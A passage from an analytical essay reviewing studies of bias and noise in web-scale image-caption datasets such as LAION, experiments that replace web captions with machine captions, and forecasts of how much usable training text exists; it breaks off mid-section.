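Tests of counting and position don't show what a model has learned about people. The critics who coined "scale beats noise" worried most about stereotypes, which they could investigate because LAION publishes its datasets. They examined the captions of one dataset in 2021, then compared it with a larger one in 2023 and 2024.

### Sexual terms in LAION-400M

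LAION-400M came with a search page that used CLIP to find images for any phrase. In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched for harmless words such as "aunty", "Nigerian" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and got pornographic images. The search tool could have been at fault, so they also searched the text of all 413.9 million captions for three words, including "desi", which refers to people of South Asian origin. They then checked whether each matching caption or its image's web address contained any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult".

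| Word | Captions with the word | Share that also matched a sexual term | Share of those matches that LAION had tagged "explicit" or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 21% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 62% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 41% |

The tags in the last column came from CLIP, and LAION said it had set them to flag too much rather than too little. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the tags were unreliable. Another possibility is that the word list matches too much harmless text, especially for "Desi". "Hot" and "adult" occur in innocent captions, and the paper doesn't say whether the seven terms had to match whole words. If they didn't, "hot" would match any web address that contains "photo", and "sex" would match "Essex".

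The percentages are rough because the audit gives no rate for an ordinary word such as "teacher", which would have shown how many matches the list produces by accident. Even so, "Desi" and "Latina" matched about twice as often as "Nun", and accidental word matches don't explain the pornographic images on the search page.

### Hateful captions in the larger dataset

Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den*, by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION's next release. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A program trained to detect misogyny and racism estimated how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive or targeted at particular people. The share of captions with a probability above one half for any of the three was 0.298 percent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in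 the larger.

That is an increase of about 15 percent. The paper reports a deliberately cautious 12 percent, which is the increase from the top of the lower estimate's margin of error to the bottom of the higher estimate's.

Any dataset that grows will contain more hateful captions, even if their share stays the same. LAION-400M had 1.2 million. At the same rate, LAION-2B-en would have had about 7 million, and the audit's estimate is about 8 million, so most of the increase comes from size alone. For a contrastive model, the share should matter more than the number, because the model learns from relative frequencies. The number can matter too, as it did for the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, and large networks sometimes memorise an example after training on it only once.

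The two datasets were also filtered differently. LAION kept pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M but lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for the larger release. Birhane and colleagues name the lower cut-off as a possible cause of the increase, along with a crawl that reached worse parts of the web. Counting only the captions in LAION-2B-en that scored above 0.3 would have helped separate the two explanations.

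The detector also makes mistakes. It gave a 90 percent probability of hate to a headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which is hostile but arguably ordinary political writing. Only three captions in a thousand scored above the threshold, so even a small error rate matters. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless caption in every thousand, a third of the captions it flagged in LAION-400M would be mistakes. Errors at the same rate in both datasets would make the proportional increase look smaller than it was. Without them, the share would have risen from about 0.2 to 0.24 percent, or by nearly a quarter. But if the larger dataset contains proportionally more political news, the rate of false alarms may have risen too.

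LAION's filter for explicit images doesn't solve the problem, because hateful text often accompanies an inoffensive picture. Among pairs whose images passed the filter at the recommended setting, 0.24 percent of captions were still probably hateful.

### Portraits labelled "criminal"

To find out whether models absorb such material, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 OpenCLIP models trained on the two datasets. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, all showing people with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The people pictured had chosen their own race and gender from a short list. Each model had to pick the best description of each portrait from eight options, such as "a photo of a criminal". The other seven replaced "criminal" with "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief"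 or "suspicious person".

The table gives the percentage of portraits labelled "criminal" by models trained on LAION-400M and by models trained on LAION-2B-en. The two small models have about 150 million parameters each and differ in how finely they divide the image. The large one has 428 million.

| Group | Small network, coarse | Small network, fine | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
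| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 16 → 1 | 21 → 14 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 9 → 1 | 13 → 21 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 11 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

With the larger dataset, the large network used the label "criminal" far more often for every group, while the small networks used it less often for almost every group and chose "human being" more often for all eight. The paper's best-known result, that use of "criminal" rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men, applies only to the large network.

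A model can apply an insulting label to everyone more often without treating groups less equally, so changes in racial bias have to be measured separately. As the data grew, the gap between the rates at which Black and White men got the label widened from 4 to 16 percentage points in the large network. It also widened in the coarse small network, from 10 to 46 points, although the label became rarer there. In the fine small network, it narrowed slightly, from 26 to 23. Measured as a ratio, the disparity fell in the large network, where Black men were 1.5 times as likely as White men to get the label before the increase in data and 1.3 times as likely after it, but rose in both small networks.

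Some of the increase in "criminal" also came from one insult replacing another. The large network labeled Black men "criminal" about 65 points more often and "suspicious person" 65 points less often. Its use of "human being" hardly changed for Black men but fell by 56 points for White women and 41 for Latina women.

The evidence about large networks is thin. Only four of the 14 models were trained on LAION-2B-en, and only one of those was large. It was also trained for longer, on about 32 billion pairs counting repeats, compared with 13 billion for its counterpart. *Into the LAION's Den* doesn't provide independent support, since the same team studied the same two datasets. Both comparisons first appeared in the same 2023 preprint, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, which focused its model tests on the large network.

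The choice of labels matters too. Seven of the eight are insulting when applied to a person, and the eighth, "human being", is rarely used to caption a portrait. Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels, wording or networks could allow for "trivially flipping the results". They reply that they copied their set-up from OpenAI's own bias test and the published example code, and still couldn't avoid these outcomes. That is a reasonable defence of the audit as a warning to developers, but it doesn't establish a general rule for how bias grows with data.

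*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) repeated the comparison with other pictures, using the large network and the coarse small one. On FairFace, a balanced collection of about 11,000 portraits, the large network assigned a crime-related label to 3 percent of faces whichever dataset it had trained on, so the jump in the overall rate didn't recur.

The labels did become less evenly spread. Al Sahili and colleagues measured racial skew as the relative difference between two groups' rates, averaged over all pairs of groups. A skew of 4 means one group gets the label five times as often as the other. For the large network, the skew rose from 2.8 to 4.0 on FairFace and from 2.2 to 4.6 on a collection of people in everyday scenes. For the small network, it fell from 1.6 to 1.3 on FairFace and rose from 0.7 to 1.3 on the scenes. Skew in labels about warmth and friendliness went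 up in some comparisons and down in others. Like the 2024 audit, these results show that a larger dataset can leave a model less fair, but the size and even direction of the change depend on the network, the pictures and the labels.

### Why more captions don't correct these associations

People rarely mention someone's ethnicity in a caption unless they have a reason to. A company's website will probably caption a photo of a Latina accountant with her name and job title, while a pornographic site may use "Latina" as a category on thousands of pages. The word then appears mostly with pornographic images, even if every caption is true. News photographs can have a similar effect, because editors choose whose arrests to illustrate.

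Captions seldom indicate who appears in a picture, so a count of the people in the images had been missing. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used AI models to find nearly 200 million people in the dataset and label their apparent gender and race. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57 percent more often than in the dataset as a whole, Black people 51 percent more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206 percent more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22 percent less often.

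By Bayes' rule, these figures correspond to the ratio that a contrastive model learns:

$$\frac{P(\text{group} \mid \text{crime word})}{P(\text{group})} = \frac{P(\text{crime word} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{crime word})}$$

The ratio is about 1.51 for Black people and 0.78 for White people, so a crime word is roughly twice as likely to accompany a picture of a Black person as one of a White person. A random sample ten times as large would give more precise estimates of the same ratios.

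A classifier assigned the labels behind these figures based on people's appearance, which may not match how they identify. Two human judges agreed only moderately about race, and the classifier's labels matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other. Labeling errors could distort the exact percentages but are unlikely to have produced a 206 percent increase.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether proportions in the data predict what models learn. For about 2,600 words that describe people, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the matching pictures with how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with women. In a linear fit, the share of women accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender bias with the main word list. The same method gave inconclusive results for race, because too few words occurred with people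 who weren't White.

The proportions in LAION-400M predicted gender bias about equally well in two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B is newer and more than ten times as large, yet it seems to have passed on much the same associations.

When Wang and colleagues increased the number of pairs without changing the mixture, their models' preference for the label "male" stayed about the same. The changes between LAION's two datasets are therefore more likely to come from differences in the mixture or the training than from size.

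### What a CLIP filter adds

Choosing image-text pairs by their CLIP scores can add CLIP's own biases to a dataset. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on an official portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a caption describing her as "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag scored 0.31. LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3 would have discarded the true caption and kept the false one.

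They blame gender bias in CLIP. However, the second caption also mentions her smile and the orange suit, which are both in the picture and may have raised its score. Changing only "astronaut" to "housewife" would have been a better test. Still, the example proves that a false caption can pass the filter when a true one fails, so the filter doesn't select for truth.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) measured how filtering changes a dataset by applying a filter that keeps the top 30 percent by CLIP score to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's pool. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. 48 percent of English captions passed, which raised their share from 35.5 percent of the pool to about 57 percent of the filtered set. Pairs from websites in Western countries also generally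 passed more often than pairs from other websites.

The filter widened the gap between the numbers of men and women in the images. Hong and colleagues ran face-recognition software on a sample of the images and analysed about 11,000 that contained a single face. Before filtering, there were 42 percent more male faces than female ones, and afterwards 64 percent more. Under a second method of guessing gender, men also passed the filter more often, at 28 percent compared with 25 percent for women. Older women and younger men had particularly low pass rates.

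When the researchers grouped faces by race, based on their similarity to labelled portraits, the filter kept the largest share of faces grouped as Black and the smallest share of those grouped as Asian, with White faces in between. So the filter didn't remove more of every group that was already rare.

Hong and colleagues had to guess people's identities, and they caution that the differences may not come from bias in CLIP. Sites with better alt text may also have pictures of different people, and an English-language model will give low scores even to good captions in other languages. Whatever the cause, the filtered dataset contains fewer people from the affected groups, and a larger crawl put through the same filter will have the same slant.

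The CLIP filter also removed most of the sexually explicit captions that DataComp's earlier screening for unsafe content had missed. Hong and colleagues found 211 such captions in a sample of about 400,000. Only 11 of them, or about 5 percent, passed the filter, compared with 30 percent of captions in general. In the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, that would still leave at least 250,000 explicit captions.

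### Dataset size and curation across many models

More than a hundred CLIP-style models are now public, so researchers can compare many training datasets instead of two. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 models on how closely they associate different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The training dataset predicted the results better than the design of the network did. Models trained on datasets with sophisticated filters, meant to improve accuracy, tended to show stronger associations.

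The tests behind this result also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, which weakens it as evidence against filtering. Most people would agree that flowers are more pleasant than insects, and more accurate models had stronger associations of this kind. Some of the extra "bias" in models trained on filtered datasets may therefore come from better learning in general. Ghate and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models by Berg and colleagues (2022), in which larger datasets were associated with less gender bias.

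A larger comparison also found an advantage for models trained on more data, at least for one type of error. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models on pictures that break a common pattern, such as men with blond hair, and recorded each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models trained on more data tended to do better on hair colour (a rank correlation of 0.57) and on types of car shown in unusual surroundings (0.41). Parameter count was almost unrelated to the car results.

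Curation also mattered. On the car test, models trained on a curated dataset of about 2 billion pairs averaged 79 percent for the worst group, compared with 54 percent for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. These averages cover different networks, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

Errors on images of blond men come from having too few examples, so a larger scrape can help. Labeling a man with a neutral expression a criminal is a different problem, because nothing in the picture shows whether he is one and the model relies on word associations from its training data. Scale can therefore reduce one kind of bias without changing the other, which may be why studies that call both "bias" seem to disagree.

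Bias in CLIP doesn't always carry over to the systems built on it. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that measurements of CLIP's bias depend on the test data. When developers connected different CLIP models to a language model and trained the combination further, the systems became alike, and differences in bias between the original models had little effect on the differences between the final systems.

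### How LAION responded

LAION estimated, when it released LAION-400M, that less than 1 percent of the images were explicit. For the next release, it replaced the dataset's three-way tag with a purpose-built classifier that gives every image a score between 0 and 1, and it let users decide what to remove. The classifier correctly labelled 96 percent of 3,000 hand-labelled images, but it scores only the image and so misses hateful text. Birhane and colleagues recommended publishing scores for the text as well, so that someone making a model for children's books could set a stricter limit than someone generating stock photos.

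The economics discouraged more thorough cleaning. In 2021 LAION estimated that every $5,000 in donations would pay for at least another billion image-text pairs. Birhane and colleagues point out that ImageNet's maintainers, by contrast, took about ten years to address offensive labels and privacy in fewer than 15 million images.

In December 2023, LAION took the much stronger step of withdrawing LAION-5B. According to Hong and colleagues, it did this after the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in the collection. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to illegal images that child-protection organisations had helped it identify. The cleaning didn't rebalance which people appear with which words, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on Re-LAION-5B to have weaker stereotypes about crime or occupation.

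## Experiments that rewrite or drop the captions

LAION's clean-up removed links but left the remaining captions unchanged. Other researchers keep the images and replace the text, usually with captions written by an AI model. This isolates the effect of the text better than filtering does, because filtering also changes the set of training images.

Repeating the experiment at several dataset sizes gives a test of the averaging reading. If both kinds of caption follow the usual scaling law with the same exponent, the gap in error between web captions and new ones is

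$$(E_{\text{web}} - E_{\text{new}}) + \frac{B_{\text{web}} - B_{\text{new}}}{D^{\beta}}$$

The gap closes as $D$ grows if the errors in web captions only enlarge $B_{\text{web}}$, but part of it remains if they raise $E_{\text{web}}$. A shrinking gap is weaker evidence than a lasting one, though, because the new captions also have faults, which may raise $E_{\text{new}}$ and hide any lasting damage caused by the web captions.

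### Replacing captions at three dataset sizes

In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on DataComp's pools with the public captioning model BLIP2. One photograph of a building with palm trees had the web caption "Italien - Ligurien". BLIP2's caption was "house in villa marina, a villa with many rooms and palm trees", which describes the picture better but omits the location. A different model's caption placed the building in Taormina, at the other end of Italy.

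The table compares CLIP-style models that trained on every image in a pool, with either the web captions or BLIP2's. Scores are in percent.

| Pool | ImageNet, web captions | ImageNet, BLIP2 captions | 38 tasks, web captions | 38 tasks, BLIP2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| 128 million | 17.6 | 28.1 | 25.8 | 35.7 |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 48.7 | 43.7 | 50.5 |

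The smallest models learned very little, so the most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. On ImageNet, the advantage of the new captions fell from 10.5 points to 2.8, as the averaging reading predicts. On the 38 tasks, it fell from 9.9 points to 6.8, but hardly changed as a share of the remaining errors (13 and 12 percent). At every size, machine captions also helped models match Flickr photographs with their captions. The network grew along with the pool, so the amount of data isn't the only difference between the rows.

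The new captions may be partly responsible for the shrinking advantage on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues found that BLIP2's captions matched their images about equally well at every dataset size, but that the number of different nouns and three-word phrases grew more slowly than in web text. If a captioner describes many kinds of bird in the same few words, captioning more bird images adds little new information.

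Most of the benefit came from images whose web captions were poor. In the 128-million pool, the researchers selected the 30 percent of images whose web captions matched them best, according to CLIP. Replacing those captions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 27.3 to 26.1 percent and raised the average on the 38 tasks by only 1.8 points.

Combining web and machine captions worked better. At the largest size, training on only the best-fitting 30 percent of web captions gave an average of 52.9 percent. Adding the other images with machine captions, except those whose machine captions also fit poorly, raised the average to 55.1 percent. In her doctoral dissertation, *Data as Foundation*, Nguyen (2026) describes this approach as asking which discarded data a developer can recover, instead of which data to discard.

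The comparison keeps the amount of training equal but not the total compute. Captioning the largest pool took 4,740 hours on A100 graphics processors, about five times as long as training one model on it. A developer could have used those hours for more training with web captions, although it could reuse the new captions to train many models.

The new text also changed how models classified people. A model trained with filtered web captions correctly identified the gender of 20 percent of Black women and 89 percent of White men in the FairFace portraits. With filtered BLIP2 captions, the figures were 37 and 74 percent. The two filtered sets contained different images, so the text may not explain all of this change.

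### DALL-E 3 and the details that people leave out

At OpenAI, Betker, Goh and colleagues wanted image generators to follow prompts more closely. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), they first trained a captioner on their own image-text pairs. Its captions were good but, like the human-written originals, tended to leave out details. The team then trained it further on a small set of captions about each picture's main subject, which produced a captioner for short descriptions. A second small set, which also covered backgrounds, colours and visible text, produced one for long descriptions.

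The first captioner learned the typical caption for each kind of picture, so it had already averaged over many stray file names and advertisements. But it still left out the details that people usually leave out. A small dataset that contained those details did more to fix this than the large one without them.

Betker and colleagues next trained three identical image generators on the same pictures. The first used only the original captions, the second used 95 percent short machine captions, and the third used 95 percent long machine captions. The researchers used CLIP to score how well the generated images matched their prompts. Both models trained on machine captions did slightly better than the first when the prompts were original captions, and much better when the prompts were long machine captions. Higher shares of machine captions gave better scores, and the researchers dropped a version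 trained on 65 percent machine captions halfway through because it was far behind.

Betker and colleagues suggest that recaptioning is "an averaging operation", because scores fluctuated less during training when they used machine captions as prompts. But all three generators trained on the same pictures, so the experiment can't show whether a larger collection would have narrowed the gap. DALL-E 3, which OpenAI trained on 95 percent machine captions, followed prompts much better than DALL-E 2, but they warn that it also had many other improvements.

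### Rewriting a billion captions

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) rewrote the captions of about 1.3 billion images that had already passed DataComp's filters. Their captioner followed the design of LLaVA-1.5 but used a newer language model, LLaMA-3. The new captions were nearly five times as long as the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-4V rated a sample for fluency and accuracy, giving the new captions 4.14 out of 5 on average and the web captions 3.71.

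The researchers then trained CLIP-style models on mixtures of the two. The table gives the percentage of correct first choices.

| Share of web captions | ImageNet category | Caption for an MSCOCO photograph | MSCOCO photograph for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7 | 57.3 | 37.7 |
| 80% | 69.2 | 61.5 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 61.9 | 42.7 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 60.9 | 40.5 |
| 0% | 36.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

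Replacing some of the captions helped with retrieval, but replacing all of them made every score worse and nearly halved accuracy on ImageNet. This may be because the new captions can leave out specific names. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the web caption was "Western Kingbird", and the new one describes a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak on a brown branch. A model can't learn the species name from that description. Keeping a tenth of the web captions recovered two thirds of the lost ImageNet accuracy. Caption length probably matters too, since the ImageNet test uses short labels and the model was trained only on long descriptions.

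*CapsFusion* (2023) reports the same loss of knowledge, along with poor scaling, in text-generating models trained on machine-written captions. To fix this, it uses ChatGPT to merge each web caption with a machine-written one, keeping the names from the web caption and the clearer sentences from the other.

Li and colleagues also tested whether larger networks make better captions unnecessary. When 20 percent of the captions were new, the score for finding MSCOCO photographs rose by 4.2 points for a small network, 4.5 for a medium one and 4.2 for a large one, whose image encoder had about 14 times as many parameters as the small one's. So even with more than a billion images, the larger networks benefited about as much from better captions as the small one did. But the researchers did not vary the number of images, and each model made only about two passes over the data.

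### When richer captions don't help

The collapse on machine captions alone recurred in a second study. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCLIP*, trained CLIP-style models either on the same web captions or on Li and colleagues' rewritten ones. Average accuracy on 38 classification tasks was 43.4 percent with the web captions and 27.8 percent with the rewritten ones.

They blame contrastive training, because a batch seldom forces a model to use details. In a search of 10 million web captions, they found 219 that contained both "bear" and "river", but only two also contained "inside" or "outside". In batches of about 16,000 pairs, such a caption would appear roughly once in 300 batches. Longer captions mention more details, but a model still doesn't need most of them if the subject is enough to identify the picture.

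SuperCLIP adds a second task, in which the image encoder has to predict all the words in the caption. Each word (or word fragment) counts in proportion to

$$w = \log\frac{N}{1+n}$$

where $N$ is the number of captions in the dataset and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more than "the" or "photo", and the task doesn't depend on which other captions are in the batch. The table gives results for the smaller of two networks, in percent.

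| Training captions | 38 tasks, CLIP | 38 tasks, SuperCLIP | Finding MSCOCO photographs, CLIP | Finding MSCOCO photographs, SuperCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 43.4 | 44.5 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Machine only | 27.8 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 30.6 |
| Both | 42.8 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 34.1 |

In the last row, CLIP trained on a mixture with 80 percent web captions, while SuperCLIP used web captions for the contrastive task and machine captions for predicting words. Using both kinds of caption gave SuperCLIP 2.8 more points in retrieval and 0.6 more in classification than using web captions alone. When SuperCLIP used only machine captions, predicting words made up for all the lost accuracy in retrieval but less than a quarter of the loss in classification. The training method is therefore only part of the problem, and the names missing from machine captions may be another part.

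The new method also helped less at larger scale. With web captions, predicting words raised the larger network's ImageNet accuracy by 4 points after 512 million training pairs but by only 1 point after 12.8 billion. Zhao and colleagues' method seems mostly to help a model learn faster from captions it could eventually learn from anyway.

Other recent work tries to make machine captions more varied or more accurate. In *Role-SynthCLIP*, Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025) told captioning models to play different roles, such as an analyst of the picture's composition. A CLIP model trained on 1 million of the resulting image-caption pairs scored 64.1 percent on MSCOCO retrieval, 2.8 points more than the best earlier model trained on machine captions, which used 5 million pairs. *i1* (2026), a recipe for training image generators, reports better results with several captions per image and treats this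 as another way to enlarge a dataset. Adding captions probably has limits, because *MobileCLIP2* (2025) notes that most of the benefit in an earlier version of its system came from the first one or two machine captions per image.

*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a captioner trained to invent fewer details. Vision-language models trained on 100 million of its captions did better than those trained on web text or other machine-written captions. Limited computing power kept the experiments to that size, so they don't show whether the advantage would last in a larger dataset.

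### Training on images alone

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues at Meta compared image encoders trained with and without captions. The encoders had 1 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion web images. Some learned from images and captions by CLIP's method. Others learned from the images alone by DINOv2's method, which alters each picture in several ways and trains the encoder to give the versions similar vectors. The researchers then connected each encoder to the same language model, trained the combination to answer questions about images, and tested it on 16 sets of questions.

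The CLIP encoders largely stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. The encoders trained without captions kept improving and had a higher average score from 5 billion parameters on. They did better on questions that depend closely on visual detail. CLIP remained better at reading text and charts until the largest encoder trained without captions had trained on 8 billion images, counting repeats.

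These results are consistent with web captions limiting what CLIP can learn from a picture. But the two methods differ in more than their use of captions, and Fan and colleagues didn't adjust the training settings for different sizes, so the plateau may have another cause. The best caption-free encoder also scored slightly below Google's SigLIP2, which learned from captions. At the same image resolution, it averaged 55.2 percent, compared with 56.3 for SigLIP2, which had trained on more than five times as many examples.

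Captions also remained involved in two ways. An encoder trained only on pictures can't label them on its own, so it relied on the language model and on later training with text. Meta had also selected the images by their captions, using the procedure that Xu and colleagues reconstructed from CLIP. Fan and colleagues did not test uncurated images.

They did find that the choice of images matters even without text. A 2-billion-parameter encoder averaged 50.8 percent after one pass over the full set. When they trained only on the 1.3 percent of images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them about 77 times, the average rose to 53.7, slightly above the 53.0 that CLIP averaged with all the images and captions. The gain came from questions about text and charts, while scores on general questions fell by 2 points.

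### Captioning models repeat their own mistakes

Machine captions can replace the errors of many web authors with those of a single model. The model that captioned DALL-E 3's training images was unreliable at describing where things were, and DALL-E 3 became unreliable at phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also invented species names for drawings of plants, and DALL-E 3 had trouble drawing plants by name. Betker and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the captions.

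In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) study what they call systematic misalignments, false statements that recur in captions when a particular thing is in the picture. For instance, a captioner might often wrongly report an enlarged heart when a chest X-ray shows a pacemaker. Such errors are hard to notice because pacemakers and enlarged hearts often do occur together.

Their method, Symbal, searches for these errors in two stages:

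1. It splits the captions into sentences, groups sentences with similar meanings, and has other AI models check them against the pictures. The group that fits worst gives the recurring false statement.
2. It takes the pictures whose captions contain that statement, groups them by appearance, and looks for what the worst-fitting group has in common.

To test Symbal, Varma and colleagues planted known errors in accurate captions for everyday photographs and in radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. For example, they might add a sentence about an absent object mainly to pictures that contained some other object. This produced 420 datasets with 1.7 million image-text pairs in total. Symbal identified both the false statement and the feature associated with it in 63.8 percent of the datasets, when any of its top five answers could count. The best of three language models that were given a sample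 of the data directly did so in 17.1 percent. In the everyday photographs, Symbal found the false statement 94 percent of the time but the associated feature only 70 percent of the time.

The researchers then applied Symbal to captions that four public models had written for MSCOCO photographs and found recurring errors. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was 3.1 times as likely to mention a handbag that wasn't there if the picture contained a bus. LLaVA-OneVision was 4.6 times as likely to get text wrong if there was a sign. In ShareGPT4V, a widely used set of machine captions, mentions of white tablecloths that weren't there were 17.2 times as common if the picture contained a table.

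These ratios show that the errors aren't random, but they don't measure how common the errors are. The tablecloth figure is also less surprising than it looks, because a captioner has little reason to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. Even so, a developer who uses one captioner for a billion images will repeat its mistakes wherever the same feature appears. Li and colleagues' captioner had the same basic design as LLaVA-1.5, so their captions may also mention handbags that aren't in the images.

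### What else changes with the captions

Recaptioning changes how captions differ from web text in style as well as how many errors they contain, and style alone can have a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared captions for the same 128 million images from BLIP2 and from a version trained further on MSCOCO's human-written captions. Training on the second version's captions raised accuracy on Flickr retrieval from 50.7 to 54.9 percent but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.1 to 22.7 percent. Those captions were also more repetitive, with 28 percent fewer distinct three-word phrases.

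Image generators are also sensitive to caption style. Li and colleagues measured how closely generated pictures resembled real photographs overall, on a scale where lower is better. When the prompts were long machine captions, a generator trained on machine captions scored 27.8 and one trained on web captions scored 36.2. When the prompts were MSCOCO's short captions, the machine-caption generator scored 37.6 and the web-caption generator scored 32.5. A test therefore favours the model whose training captions resemble the test's prompts.

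The new captions also bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. BLIP2 had trained on 129 million image-text pairs, including MSCOCO, and Li and colleagues' captioner used OpenAI's CLIP to process images. A model trained on these systems' captions benefits indirectly from that data, while a model trained on web captions does not. *MobileCLIP2* found that results improved when the captioner itself had trained on better-filtered data, so part of the apparent benefit of clean captions comes from the captioner's own training.

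With these complications, the evidence on averaging differs by task. For naming the main subject of a picture, the advantage of machine captions shrank as the data grew, and in Li and colleagues' set of 1.3 billion images, web captions were better than machine captions alone. This is the expected result if errors about the subject mostly cancel out and web captions contain names that machine captions omit. For matching pictures with full descriptions, adding machine captions still helped at that size, so using more web captions had not made up for what they lacked.

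That lasting gap could come from false captions, missing details or a mismatch in style, and the averaging reading concerns only the first. To separate these causes, researchers would have to correct the false statements in web captions without changing their length, style or omissions, and then compare the corrected and uncorrected versions at several dataset sizes. None of these studies did that.

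## What the argument implies for forecasts of the data supply

Most text on the web fails the filters that developers of language models normally apply. If models need filtered text, usable text is scarce and could soon limit how far developers can scale. But if large models can also learn from the rejected text, developers have several times as much usable text as the normal filters leave, and almost fifty times as much as strict filters leave.

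In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, projected when developers would use up two kinds of text. They expected high-quality text, such as books, papers and selected web pages, to run out before 2026, and low-quality text to run out some time between 2030 and 2050. The median dates for the two kinds were 8 or 16 years apart, depending on the method, so the forecast depended heavily on whether scale makes up for noise.

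### How much text there is

Two findings then changed the estimate. Researchers found that carefully filtered web text trains models at least as well as hand-picked collections, and that models can be trained on the same text several times without much harm. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the two categories with a single "effective" stock of public text written by people.

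They started with the pages that search engines can find. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, an average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

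They then made two adjustments. For quality, they judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They cite an experiment in which a model did best on a tenth of the original crawl, and adding more of the crawl seemed no better than repeating that tenth. For repetition, they multiplied the result by 3 to 5. With values near the middle of both ranges, the calculation is

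$$510 \text{ trillion} \times 0.2 \times 4 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of data at about 300 trillion tokens in their summary, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In the paper, they projected a stock of around 400 trillion tokens in 2028, which was their median date for the first training run to use all of it. Their 80 percent interval for that date was 2026 to 2032.

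The no-filtering reading replaces 0.2 with 1, which makes the stock five times as large. But Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would use up a fivefold increase in less than two years. The choice matters less than it did in 2022 because the newer estimate already counts most of the web as usable.

Epoch AI has since moved the date earlier, though its estimate of the stock has changed little. In its 2025 forecast, *AI in 2030*, it put the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and thought developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. One reason for an early date is overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than would be optimal for the compute. Developers do this because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

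It's hard to tell whether this has already happened, because developers often don't disclose how much text they use. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. For a run of $C$ operations, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

or about 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, the same compute would process about 220 trillion, which is most of the effective stock.

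### What filters leave of Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues base their own projection on a version of Common Crawl that contains all 240 trillion tokens collected before 2023. The table shows how much of this text would remain after their loose filter (RefinedWeb) or their strict filter (DCLM-Baseline). The last column gives the largest training run that four passes over the remaining text could supply at 20 tokens per parameter.

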